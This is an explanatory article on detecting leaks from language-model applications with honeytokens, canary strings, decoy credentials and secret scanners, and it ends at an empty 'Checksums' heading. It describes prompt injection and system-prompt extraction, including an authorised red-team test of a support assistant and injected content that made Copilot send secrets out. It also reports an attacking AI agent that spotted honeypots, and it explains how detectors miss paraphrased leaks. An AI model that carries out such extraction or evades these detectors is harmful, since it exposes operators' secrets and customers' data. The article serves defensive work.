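# Honeytokens and secret scanning of language model output as triggers for security incidents

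## What can leak from a language model, and what are honeytokens and secret scanning?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it is given. Companies build applications on these models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, which often handle material that users should not see, including the operator's instructions, internal documents, and sometimes passwords or keys. The model can include any of this in an answer. Honeytokens and secret scanning are two ways for an operator to notice such leaks. A honeytoken is a planted piece of data with no legitimate use, so its appearance or use signals a leak. A secret scanner is software that searches text for likely credentials. Both come from older areas of computer security, where they were used to protect databases and source code. Each produces an alert that something may be wrong,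 which a person or another program must then assess and act on.

### An example application

An online shop might have a customer-service assistant on its website. The shop's developers have written a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the application places before the customer's messages and normally does not show. The instructions might be to discuss only orders and returns, and to grant refunds of up to 50 euros without asking a colleague. The shop also stores help articles and order notes, and for each question the application fetches the passages that resemble it most (engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The assistant also has a tool, a function that looks up parcels in the courier's system. That system answers only requests that include an API key, a long string that identifies the shop and works much like a password. Such a key is a secret,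 or credential, which means a value that grants access.

A customer asks where her parcel is. The application joins the system prompt, the conversation and the retrieved passages into one long text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a request to run the lookup tool on her order number. Ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends it back to the model, which then writes the answer to the customer. Many operators route this traffic through a gateway, which is software between the application and the model that can inspect, change or stop requests and answers.

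The API key never needs to enter the context. The software that calls the courier can attach it, so the model has no key to reveal. But a developer in a hurry can paste the key into the system prompt, and the assistant will work just as well. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, an article by Auth0, a company that sells access-control software, stresses that this mistake produces no error and no log entry showing that the model now has the key.

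### How the text gets out

In the simplest kind of leak, a customer asks the assistant for its instructions and the assistant recites them. Developers often add a line to the system prompt that forbids this, but the line is only more text in the context, and the model may not follow it.

Models also copy well. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RepeatLeakage*, had three open models either repeat a sentence or complete a fact such as "The capital of France is", and then added random noise to the models' internal representation of the nouns. In Microsoft's Phi-3, on one set of facts, the noise cut the probability of the right completion from 0.94 to 0.66, but the probability of a correct repetition fell only from 0.996 to 0.991. Peng and colleagues infer that a model repeating text relies on the context and hardly at all on its training, so a recited system prompt is probably the true one.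 The test was narrow. It scored only the first word or word-piece of each repetition, and one of the models, Qwen2, gave erratic results when the sentence to repeat was itself a question. Still, the same group extracted system prompts from applications in OpenAI's GPT Store and from the ChatGPT website. Accurate copying is bad for the operator, but it also means a planted string can work as a detector, because the string tends to come out intact with the text around it.

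Prompt injection is text written by an outsider that makes the model follow the outsider's instructions. It can be in the outsider's own chat message, or in a document that the application later retrieves for somebody else. For example, an outsider might put it in a note attached to an order, and the model might then read it while answering another customer's question. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security tests, explains that a database can tell a command from a value, but a language model receives the system prompt, messages, documents and tool results as a single stream, with no enforced boundary between trusted and untrusted text. The damage may also occur outside the chat window. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes an attack in which injected content made Microsoft's Copilot send secrets to an outsider without any action by the user. Microsoft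 patched the flaw in May 2025.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 that closely resembles the shop's assistant, in which the security company Quarkslab carried out an authorised test attack on a client's support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself, and refused about 130 times before the first leak. It eventually leaked its tool calls with their arguments, the documents it had retrieved and the output of its own safety classifier, but never its system prompt, so a honeytoken placed only there would have raised no alarm. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. That seems too strong for material the application could have kept out of the context, but it is fair to say that rules written into the prompt are not a reliable defence.

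The harm from such a leak depends on what the assistant can access. The security firm Pen Test Partners found four flaws in the rail company Eurostar's chatbot. One was disclosure of information through prompt injection, according to CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. Eurostar has since fixed all four. The chatbot was not connected to sensitive customer data (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the testers were warning about a later version that might handle bookings or accounts. Sometimes a leak is only embarrassing. In October 2026, the hidden instructions of WhatsApp's chatbot became public, including an order not to mention privacy complaints (Ofonagoro, 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*).

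Text can also leak without an attacker. The shop's order notes cover thousands of customers, and retrieval picks passages by their similarity to the question. If the search doesn't check who is asking, one customer's question can bring up another customer's address, and the model will include it in the answer. Auth0 recommends using ordinary code to filter the documents by the user's permissions before the model receives them. That may not be enough when several companies share one retrieval system, because attackers may be able to infer things about another company's documents even when login controls work, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

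A model can also leak memorised training data. Developers have trained models on logs, emails, chat threads and public code, and a model can reproduce passages of these, sometimes even after its developers have cleaned the data, as SC Media warned in an earlier article. This matters most for the shop if it has trained its model further on old support conversations. Otherwise, a memorised key in an answer probably belongs to a stranger.

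The remaining route is through copies of the model's contexts and answers. Applications store these in logs so that engineers can trace faults, and the company that runs the model receives the same text. Someone who reads those logs or breaks into that company can get the text without using the assistant. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*, a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, describes such a weakness from August 2026. Researchers found that weaker models could extract API keys and passwords from the encrypted reasoning records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and public logs exposed thousands of private items.

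### Two detectors

Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* defines a honeytoken as data whose sole purpose is to alert its owner when someone accesses it. Because the owner created it, they know exactly what to look for and don't have to guess what a secret looks like. The shop could use two kinds. A marker string is detected by a program when it appears in text, so the developers could put a random string in the system prompt and have the gateway search every answer for it. A decoy credential looks like a real secret and raises an alarm when someone tries to use it, so the developers could leave a fake courier key among the order notes.

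An alert from a honeytoken is strong evidence of a problem because, in Zeltser's words, "nothing legitimate should trigger" it, though the operator has to make sure that nothing does. Zeltser adds that planted web addresses cause the most false alarms, because curious colleagues click on them and indexing programs fetch every link they find.

Unlike a honeytoken, a secret scanner needs nothing planted beforehand. Since it is not known which secret will leak, the scanner searches for the form that secrets tend to have, such as a fixed prefix or an unusually random run of characters. Some scanners also compare the text with a list of known values. A scanner can therefore catch the shop's real key, a key that a customer pasted in by mistake, or a stranger's key from the training data. However, harmless strings can have the same form, and many sensitive things have no distinctive form. A scanner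 for credentials will miss the 50-euro refund limit and the other customer's address. Davis (2026), in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left Chat*, criticizes commercial data loss prevention tools more broadly because most of their detection still relies on patterns and keywords, though whether a text is sensitive depends on its context.

Honeytokens and secret scanning cover different leaks, with some overlap. A marker string can reveal that the system prompt leaked even if the prompt contained no credential. A scanner can catch a credential from any part of the context. Checking the model's answers can't detect the theft of text from logs or from the model's provider. The operator's best chance of detecting that theft is a decoy credential, which works only if the thief tries to use it.

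### Where the ideas came from

The word "honeytoken" comes from "honeypot", a decoy computer that exists only for intruders to attack. Augusto Paes de Barros coined it in 2003 on a mailing list about honeypots, and Lance Spitzner, a well-known writer on the subject, adopted it the same year. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, credits Spitzner with the formal concept and with four categories: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials (today's decoy credentials).

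Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to passwords in 2013. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often unscramble them. In their scheme, the site stores several passwords for each account, one real and the rest "honeywords", and a separate server stores only the position of the real one. A thief who unscrambles the whole list still does not know which password is real, and trying to log in with a honeyword sets off an alarm. With 19 honeywords beside each real password, a thief who picks at random has a one in 20 chance of choosing the real one. The thief's odds improve if the honeywords are less plausible than the real password, and every later decoy has the same weakness.

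The company Thinkst runs a free honeytoken service, Canarytokens, which offers dozens of token types and notifies the owner by email or an automatic web message. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas, and is why many sources say "canary" instead of "honeytoken".

Secret scanners were developed separately, for source code. Programmers often leave keys in code by accident, and shared repositories keep old versions, so a deleted key remains in the history. Weinberg describes three scanners that represent the main methods. TruffleHog combines text patterns with a threshold for randomness, Gitleaks uses patterns that users can configure, and GitGuardian uses machine learning to classify what it finds.

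Tools for language models combined honeytokens with secret scanning. Rebuff, an open-source prompt injection detector from 2023, was among the first to put a canary word in a prompt and check the model's answer for it. When the word appeared, Rebuff could also store the message that caused the leak to help recognise similar attacks later.

### OWASP's categories and its advice

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. The guidance has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers commonly treat OWASP's lists as a baseline. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications on 3 August 2026, replacing the 2025 edition that many articles still cite.

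Sensitive information disclosure ranks second in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of OWASP's list. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* dealt mainly with exposure through a model's output, and counted credentials as sensitive data along with personal, financial and business information. The 2026 definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data that leaves "through an unauthorized channel". According to Respan, the channels include tool-call arguments, retrieved passages, logs and even the timing of responses, and OWASP wants operators to apply the same rules to each of them as to the answer. A scanner that checks only final answers would miss leaks through these other channels.

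The 2025 list had a separate entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which OWASP defined as the risk that a system prompt contains sensitive information "that was not intended to be discovered". In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry hidden context exposure, ranked it eighth and extended it to developer instructions, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions. In the Quarkslab case, the system prompt did not leak but much of the other hidden context did, which shows why the wider category makes sense.

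Respan reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, found enough detail to classify 6,639, and based a quarter of its new ranking on this incident data and three quarters on a vote of practitioners. The votes and the incident data agreed on sensitive information disclosure but not on prompt injection, which ranked first but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to companies defending hard against injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but public counts cannot distinguish good defence from poor detection, because an operator with no detector has little to report.

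In both editions, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the system prompt, to keep credentials out of it, and never to rely on it as the only security control. OWASP also argues that disclosure of the prompt is not the real risk. For example, if the shop's refund limit exists only in the system prompt, a customer who learns of it can then persuade the model to exceed it. The flaw is that the shop relied on a language model for a financial control, and the remedy is to enforce the limit in ordinary code. Attackers can also work out many of the rules by watching how the assistant responds, without ever seeing the exact wording, and a marker string won't detect that.

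The same OWASP text also recommends an independent system that inspects the model's output, because neither training nor instructions can guarantee that a model won't reveal its prompt. Searching the output for a honeytoken placed in the prompt is about the simplest such inspection. If the honeytoken appears in an answer, the shop knows that hidden text has reached a customer, and that a real key in the same prompt could have leaked too. A decoy credential doesn't break the rule against secrets in prompts, because it doesn't give access to anything.

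## How does a string planted in a prompt reveal a leak?

A marker string has to be too unlikely for anyone to produce by chance, so the shop's developers generate it at random. They also record where they put it, so that when the gateway finds the string in an answer, the alert can include where it came from.

The procedure takes only a few lines of pseudocode:

```
# when a session starts
source = "system prompt, session " + session_id
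marker = random_hex(32)          # 32 characters, 128 bits
registry[marker] = source
prompt = insert(marker, system_prompt)

# for every answer, before the customer sees it
text = normalise(answer)         # lower case, letters and digits only
for marker in registry:
    if marker in text:
        raise_alert(registry[marker], session_id, time_now)
```

The random characters should come from a generator designed for security, since an outsider may be able to predict the output of an ordinary one. The open-source library pytector uses Python's `secrets` module. A long list of registered strings need not slow the search much. grith's *canary secret detection*, the documentation for a filter on what AI agents send out, describes checking for all the strings in a single pass with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines them into one search structure. When the filter finds a match, it blocks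 the transmission and writes the string's identifier and label to the audit record.

### Where to put the string

Peng and colleagues found that models copy text accurately, but a model that recites its prompt may still leave the string out. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested the checks in Rebuff and in Vigil, another open-source detector, on a document assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both tools put a random hexadecimal word in front of the system prompt. The researchers sent 11,000 messages of kinds they had already confirmed would extract the instructions. The model recited its instructions but never included Vigil's word, and it included Rebuff's in at most 1% of its answers to any type of attack.

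The attacks asked for the model's "instructions", and Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat the word as part of them. The punctuation around Vigil's word may also have looked like the marks that programmers put around comments. Placing Vigil's word between two sentences of the prompt did not help. The researchers then added a line to Rebuff's version, telling the model that the word was a secret to include only if someone asked for its instructions. After that, the word appeared in 41% to 94% of the leaks, depending on the type of attack.

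GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may behave differently, but developers can easily check by extracting their own prompt and seeing whether the string comes out with it. Without that step, an automated test can mislead them. *Plant a canary token to detect system-prompt leaks*, a guide for the chatbot testing tool pytest-wardenbot, describes a test in which developers plant a string, run a collection of attacks and confirm that the string never appears. A chatbot that recited its prompt without the string would pass this test, just like one that kept its prompt hidden.

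In a system that retrieves documents, developers can put strings between the retrieved passages or inside them. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called CanaryRAG, which inserts random strings after retrieval, so the stored documents stay unchanged. On a medical assistant, strings at the start of sentences caught 98.2% of ordinary extraction attempts, and strings between passages caught 97.4%. Strings at the end of sentences did about as well, but Xie and colleagues prefer the start because a sentence can leak before a string at its end appears.

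### Searching the answer

An exact comparison misses the string if the model adds a space or changes a capital letter, so most detectors clean up the text first. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a study of models trained on fictitious secrets, removes everything except letters and digits before comparing. It also decodes text written in Base64, a common way of representing data as plain characters. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, also accepts near matches to its 28-character planted string. It slides a window along the text and counts the single-character edits needed to turn the window into the string, allowing about four.

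Searching the output for a planted string doesn't detect a paraphrase, and it can also miss other leaks. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes an audit in which the model answers 1 if a planted string is in its context and 0 if it isn't, so the answer discloses a fact about the context without containing the string. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* distinguishes in its title between finding the string, which is evidence of (a "witness" to) a leak, and finding nothing, which doesn't certify that there was no leak.

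Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so half the string may appear on the customer's screen before the model has written the rest. CanaryRAG therefore holds back a short piece of text, at least as long as the longest planted string. It joins each piece to the next, searches the pair, and releases the earlier piece only if the pair contains no planted string. Xie and colleagues found that this had little effect on response times. CanaryRAG compares tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Comparing characters seems safer, because the same characters can split into different tokens depending on the text around them.

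An operator can also treat a missing string as the warning. CanaryRAG runs a second copy of each request with an added instruction to print the planted strings. If they don't appear, the user's message may be suppressing them. Vigil's project page, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, lists "goal hijacking" alongside prompt leakage as something its strings can detect. To detect hijacking, the application tells the model to include the string in every answer, and an answer without it suggests that the model has stopped following the operator's instructions.

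### One string or many

The simplest arrangement is to use one string for all customers. The gateway can identify the conversation it is checking, so a shared string is enough to link a leaked answer to a session. But if the shop's prompt turns up on a public forum, the shop can't use a shared string to tell which conversation the text came from. Anyone who has seen the prompt also knows the string. pytest-wardenbot advises developers to replace a string after a leak, as they would a password.

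Vigil generates a new string for every session, so a prompt posted on a forum could be traced to one conversation. If each customer has a separate string and one customer's string appears in an answer to another, the application has probably carried text between them. With a string for each document, the shop can tell which order note or help article leaked. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends putting identifiable markers in the data that a company sends to an outside model. A company that used a different marker for each provider could tell which provider's copy had leaked.

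Thousands of random strings require a registry that the shop must store and protect. The alternative is to compute each string with a keyed hash. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length value that looks random, and HMAC is a standard way of adding a secret key, so that only someone with the key can calculate the result. For session 48213, the shop would compute:

```
marker = first 128 bits of HMAC-SHA256(key, "session 48213")
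```

When a string turns up, the shop can recompute the string for each session in its records until one matches, since it can't run this function backwards. The match shows which session the string came from, and the shop has to protect only the key. An outsider without the key can't invent a valid string for another session but can copy one they have seen, so a valid string shows where the text came from but not who posted it.

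### The chance of an accidental match

A random 128-bit string has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, of matching any particular run of 32 hexadecimal characters. If the gateway checks 4,000 positions in each of a billion answers, it makes 4 × 10¹² comparisons. The probability of even one accidental match is at most

4 × 10¹² × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²⁶.

With a million strings in the registry, the limit rises to 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰. Accepting up to four wrong characters makes a match with a single string about two billion times more likely, but the probability is still only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

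Shorter strings are much more likely to match by accident. Rebuff's default is eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits. For that length, the same calculation gives about 930 accidental matches if the answers consist entirely of random hexadecimal text. Real answers don't, but an assistant that often quotes order codes or file fingerprints could plausibly produce a few. Under the same assumption of random text, Vigil's default of 16 characters reduces the expected number from 930 to about 0.0000002.

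### What a match proves

The calculation shows that a long random string did not get into the answer by chance, but the string could have come from somewhere other than the system prompt. The calculation therefore doesn't fully support the pytest-wardenbot guide, which says there are "no false positives", or a comment in pytector's code, which says that if the string appears, "the system prompt was leaked".

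A customer might have found the shop's prompt on a forum and pasted it into the chat to ask what it was. The gateway can rule this out by searching the customer's message for the string too. The string might also have come from the model's training. *AgentFairBench* publishes its string so that a model trained on the public files may reproduce it. The same string marks a private part of the test, so its appearance proves a leak of the private part only if the model's developers never had the public files.

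Even when the string did come from the prompt, the rest of the prompt may not have leaked. LangChain's *Agent Architecture* includes a demonstration of Rebuff in which the user asks only for "the hex token provided above". If the model complies, the alarm goes off even though the answer contains no instructions. The extra line that Gakh and Bahsi added increases this ambiguity because it gives the model a rule about when to print the word. The word's appearance may then show only that the model interpreted a message as a request for its instructions, which is useful to know but is weaker evidence that the rest of the prompt leaked.

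A match does not prove bad intent either. An engineer looking for a fault may ask the assistant to print its prompt. A customer may ask for the exact wording of the returns policy, and the model may quote a passage that contains a string. The shop can avoid the second case by planting strings only in documents that the assistant should never quote. syphon1c's *canary token user guide*, written for a tool that gives each user a separate string, lists several harmless causes of alarms, including shared accounts and tests that reuse user IDs.

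Xie and colleagues found that CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless questions, depending on the collection of documents. Some of these alarms may have come from the second copy of the request, where a missing string triggers the alarm, so the rate for planted strings alone could be lower. At 0.15%, an assistant that answers 10,000 harmless questions a day would produce about 15 false alarms daily.

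For this reason, Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. If each harmless question has a 0.15% chance of causing an alarm, the probability of three or more in 20 questions is about four in a million. This assumes that the alarms are independent. A customer who keeps asking for exact quotations may set off one after another, and would then have a much higher risk of being blocked.

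### Decoys among real secrets

A marker string reveals that nearby text has leaked, but a thief may extract just one credential from the context and leave the rest. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for the chance that planted decoys reveal such a theft. The context contains m real secrets and k decoys, and the thief gets the model to reveal one of them, chosen at random. If b is the probability that the detector misses a decoy that has leaked, then

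probability of detection = k/(m+k) × (1 − b).

The fraction is the chance that the thief picks a decoy, and the second factor is the chance that the detector detects it. With six decoys, two real secrets and a miss rate of 0.01, the chance of an alarm is 6/8 × 0.99, or about 0.74. In roughly a quarter of thefts, the thief gets a real secret and no decoy triggers an alarm. The honeywords from the previous section are the case with one real password and 19 decoys.

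Each added decoy helps less than the one before. With two real secrets, the shop would need 20 decoys to reach 0.90. Removing the real secrets from the context is far more effective, because with m = 0 a single decoy gives 0.99. A thief who takes more than one secret is also easier to catch. If the thief picks two of the eight at random, the chance that at least one is a decoy is 96%.

The formula assumes that the thief can't tell the decoys from the real secrets. A note in the context such as "use this key for the courier" would break that assumption, and Chauhan and Revankar warn that the fraction can then fall sharply. In their prototype, the software that runs the tools reads the real credentials from a separate store, and the decoys appear only in the text that the model sees.

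The thief may also be an AI agent that has learned what decoys look like. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues about them, but in only 19% without the clues. These honeypots were whole decoy computers, which an agent can probe in many more ways than a single string, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a capable attacker picks at random. There is also little evidence on how much protection decoys add. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system that uses deception with an equally well-secured one that doesn't.

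### Making decoys look real

A wrong prefix, an unusual length or an invalid checksum (characters calculated from the rest of the key to catch typing errors) can reveal that a credential is a decoy. Chauhan and Revankar's generator, DP-HONEY, learns from real credentials of each format. It counts how often each character follows each other character, adds random noise to the counts, and generates new strings from the noisy counts. The noise limits how much any one real credential can influence the generator, a mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy. This protects the real credentials but doesn't guarantee that the decoys are convincing.

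Chauhan and Revankar test whether the decoys can be told apart from real credentials by checking their format, randomness and character sequences, and by training a small neural network to separate the two. They give no scores for these tests. They report only how well the detector caught leaked decoys, including a 99% detection rate when a single decoy leaked. A generator that works from pairs of neighbouring characters can't compute a checksum, which depends on the whole string, so credential formats with a checksum would need an extra step.

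Weinberg's PHANTOM focuses on the text around the secret. It fills each decoy with names from a profile of the organisation, which lists its domain, services, databases and cloud region. For an invented payments company called Payflow, a decoy Amazon key comes with a user name like "payflow_payments_api_deploy" instead of "admin". Weinberg generated 32 decoys this way and 32 from fixed templates, and scored each from 0 to 1 for believability. PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778 and the templates 0.576. Most of the difference came from how well the decoys fitted the organisation and from a "human acceptance" score, which was 100% for PHANTOM and 6.2% for the templates. Almost none came from the format of the credentials.

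No people took part in that evaluation, however. "Human acceptance" is a score a program calculates by fixed rules, mostly from the same measure of fit. The program gives higher scores to decoys that mention the organisation's names, which PHANTOM inserts, so the result was close to certain. The format check has a similar weakness, because PHANTOM puts 17 random characters after the prefix of an Amazon key and the program checks for 17, but real keys of this type have 16. Using an organisation's own names is a sensible idea, but the experiment doesn't show that it would fool an attacker.

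Language models can also write decoys. Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, used several models to produce seven kinds of decoy, including log files, invoices and configuration files. A program that tries to tell real passwords from decoys succeeded 15.15% of the time against honeywords from GPT-3.5, compared with 29.29% against those made with Juels and Rivest's method. The best prompts for one model often worked less well on another, so an operator who changes models would have to test the decoys again.

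### Documents with hidden identifiers

Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, plant strings in files and search for them in a language model's input rather than its output. They consider a thief who has copied thousands of files and asks a cloud AI service to find the valuable ones, and an employee who pastes a confidential document into a public chatbot. In both cases, a filter at the AI service could use the string to identify the document before it reaches the model.

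Each canary document carries a 128-bit identifier, which the organisation computes from a secret key and the file name using HMAC. To mark an existing document, the software hides the identifier in unusual spaces, invisible characters and look-alike letters. It can also use GPT-2, an early language model, to generate a new document with word choices that encode the identifier. The filter extracts any identifier and looks it up in a registry. In another version, the document carries a digital signature, which the filter can verify with the organisation's public key, so the AI service needs neither a registry nor a shared secret.

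With ten million identifiers in the registry, the probability that a random value matches one of them is about 2.9 × 10⁻³². Raz and colleagues also ran their decoders 800 times on unmarked documents and found no false matches. Eight hundred trials are too few to confirm such a small probability, so the claim depends on the calculation.

The identifiers survive copying much better than rewriting. After ordinary copying and routine clean-up, the filter recovered every identifier from the marked documents and 99% of those from the generated ones. After clean-up aimed at hidden characters, it recovered none from the marked documents but 97% from the generated ones. After a language model had paraphrased the text, it recovered none from either kind. Hidden identifiers therefore suit files that people copy whole, but they would be a poor choice for detecting leaks in the shop assistant's answers,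 because the assistant usually rewords what it retrieves.

The researchers also tested the system against ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment. Their prototype ransomware used a language model to plan each step. Of the 288 files on the test computer, two were candidates for carrying an identifier. Without the filter, the attack finished in about three minutes. When the filter was on, it detected a canary document in the file contents that the ransomware sent to the model, after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in another. It then blocked all further requests, and the ransomware encrypted nothing.

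These runs depended on favourable conditions. The ransomware chose ten files by their names, and the canary documents had names like "Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt". If it had chosen other files, the filter would have had nothing to find. All its requests also passed through the researchers' own filter. In practice, the AI service or the company's network would have to run such a filter, and a thief who used a model on their own computer would avoid it.

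### Prompts that contain no secrets

A marker string may seem pointless if the shop follows OWASP's advice and keeps credentials out of the system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) acknowledges that a leaked prompt need not be harmful, and that attackers value it for the privileged information it contains. Extraction is also common. The same paper cites a study in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to it. An alarm every time a curious customer recovers a harmless prompt would waste the shop's time.

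But the shop may not know that its prompt is harmless. A developer may have pasted a key into it without anyone noticing, as Auth0 warned. Some operators also consider the wording itself valuable. *Module 7*, from the security company F5, compares disclosing a prompt to disclosing sensitive source code, and Gakh and Bahsi note that people buy and sell prompts.

The better reason to plant a marker is that the system prompt shares the context with everything else the assistant reads. A customer who can get the assistant to recite its instructions may also be able to get it to recite another customer's order note. The string takes very little effort to add and warns the shop of this risk, even if the prompt contains nothing worth stealing. The shop doesn't need the string if it has published its prompt and the context never holds anything private, because it would have no reason to act on an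 alarm.

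## How does a pattern scanner find credentials in a model's answer?

A secret scanner usually has to detect credentials it has no record of. Every detection method misses some secrets and flags some harmless text, so most scanners combine several. Most of these methods were designed for source code and don't always suit a chatbot's prose, which also arrives a few characters at a time.

### Fixed prefixes

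Many companies start their keys with a fixed label. GitLab's personal tokens begin with `glpat`, GitHub's with `ghp_` and Amazon's long-term cloud keys with `AKIA`. The manual for Gitleaks describes such keys as easy to detect. A scanner finds them with a regular expression, which is a compact notation for a pattern of characters. Semgrep, a company that makes code-checking software, publishes one for Amazon key identifiers that allows eight different beginnings. With only two of them, it reads:

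```
\b(AKIA|ASIA)[A-Z0-9]{16}\b
```

The round brackets list the permitted four-character prefixes, separated by a vertical bar. `[A-Z0-9]{16}` requires exactly 16 capital letters or digits after the prefix, for a total of 20 characters. The `\b` at each end is a word boundary, so the pattern does not match inside a longer run of letters, digits or underscores.

Random text almost never fits such a pattern. In random Base64 text, AKIA followed by 16 capitals or digits would begin at about one position in 170 billion, even without the boundaries. But a match isn't necessarily a key. Amazon uses AKIA for long-term keys and ASIA for temporary ones, but the full pattern from Semgrep also accepts AGPA, which labels a group of users, and AROA, which labels a role. Neither identifier gives access to anything. The Amazon rule in Debian's *gitleaks.toml*, a settings file for Gitleaks, accepts only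 AKIA, so it avoids alarms about groups and roles but misses temporary keys.

An Amazon key also has two parts, a 20-character identifier and a 40-character secret access key. An attacker needs both, according to GitLab's *Exposure of confidential secret or token AWS access token*. The secret part has no prefix. The pattern in the security company Trellix's *Amazon Web Services Keys* accepts almost any 40 Base64 characters, so it also matches every SHA-1 hash, a common kind of file fingerprint. The identifier is much easier to recognise, and because people usually store the two parts together, finding it is a good sign that the secret part is nearby.

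Prefix rules miss passwords, keys without a label, and new formats that no rule covers yet. Bifrost's *Secrets Detection*, from the manual of a commercial gateway, lists 222 rules, mostly for well-known services such as Slack and Stripe. There is probably no rule for the shop's courier, so the shop would have to write its own, which is only possible if the courier's keys have a recognisable form.

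### Words near the value

Some scanners use keywords only to save time. The Amazon rule in the Debian file applies its regular expression only to text that contains "AKIA", and *pleno-dlp*, another scanner, requires such keywords for every custom rule. These keywords don't help a scanner find credentials that the regular expression would miss.

A keyword alone can also be evidence. Yelp's *detect-secrets 1.5.0* (2024) documents an open-source scanner whose keyword detector ignores the value and looks for variable names that programmers often give to secrets. It can catch a password such as "le3tc0de", which no prefix rule would recognise. It misses `login = "hunter2"` because "login" isn't one of the names it looks for.

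Other scanners look for a keyword near the value as well as checking the value's form. *Secrets Detection Guardrail*, the manual page for the scanner in TrueFoundry's gateway, describes a rule that flags 32 or more hexadecimal characters only when a word like "secret", "token" or "password" is nearby. For the secret part of an Amazon key, the scanner also requires "secret" or "access" near the 40 characters. This requirement should prevent most of the false alarms about SHA-1 hashes.

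Rules written for code can fail on prose. TrueFoundry's password rule requires an assignment such as `password=` followed by a value in quotation marks. An assistant is more likely to write "The courier password is tulip42", which contains the keyword but not the punctuation. The shop could write a looser rule that flags any word after "password is", but that rule would also flag "Your password is case-sensitive".

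### Randomness

Software usually generates keys at random, so a scanner can look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum covers each distinct character. "aaaa" has an entropy of 0, and "abcd" has an entropy of 2.

A string's length limits its entropy. In a string of n characters, every character that occurs makes up at least 1/n of the string, so −log₂ pᵢ is at most log₂ n. H is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed log₂ n. It reaches log₂ n only if all the characters are different.

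The Shannon entropy of a 20-character string is at most log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits per character. A scanner that requires 4.5 bits can't flag such a string, however random it is. A string needs at least 23 characters to reach that threshold, and at 23 they must all be different. An Amazon key identifier has 20 characters, so a scanner with this threshold needs a prefix rule to find it.

The current version of detect-secrets has a default entropy limit of 4.5 for Base64 strings, according to Yelp. The default for hexadecimal strings is 3.0, because with only 16 possible characters their entropy can't exceed 4. LiteLLM's *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* describes a gateway that uses detect-secrets but sets both limits to 3.0. Short keys can exceed that limit, but so can ordinary words such as "documentation", which scores 3.24. However, detect-secrets mainly applies this test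 to strings in quotation marks, so it skips most prose.

Gitleaks requires an entropy of at least 3.5 for secrets of no particular format, as its creator, Zachary Rice, explains in *Rare Not Random*. A string needs at least 12 characters to reach 3.5. The pattern that selects these candidates accepts strings as short as ten characters, so ten- and eleven-character passwords can match the pattern but always fail the entropy test. Rice's example, the password "mcjrx4", scores 2.58, the maximum for six characters.

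One remedy is to adjust the entropy limit to the string's length. The source code of CredSweeper, a scanner from Samsung, contains a filter for Base64 strings that requires at least 3.9 bits of entropy at 20 characters, 4.4 at 32 and 5.0 from 60 upwards. These values follow the typical entropy of random strings of each length.

Rice proposes a different measure, token efficiency, which is the number of characters in a string divided by the number of tokens. Language model tokenizers give common words a single token but break unfamiliar strings into many short ones. "lookingatcomputer" has 17 characters and three tokens, a score of 5.7, while a made-up GitHub key of 24 characters takes 22 tokens and scores 1.1. Rice treats strings below about 2.5 as possible secrets, and found that this caught far more of the real secrets in a labelled collection than entropy did. Betterleaks, the successor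 to Gitleaks that Rice develops at Aikido Security, now uses token efficiency. The measure still misses passwords made of ordinary words, such as "password123".

Neither measure can distinguish a key from a harmless random string, such as a file fingerprint or an order code. Both measures would also flag the shop's own marker string, so the gateway should search for marker strings first and label those alerts correctly.

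### Checksums

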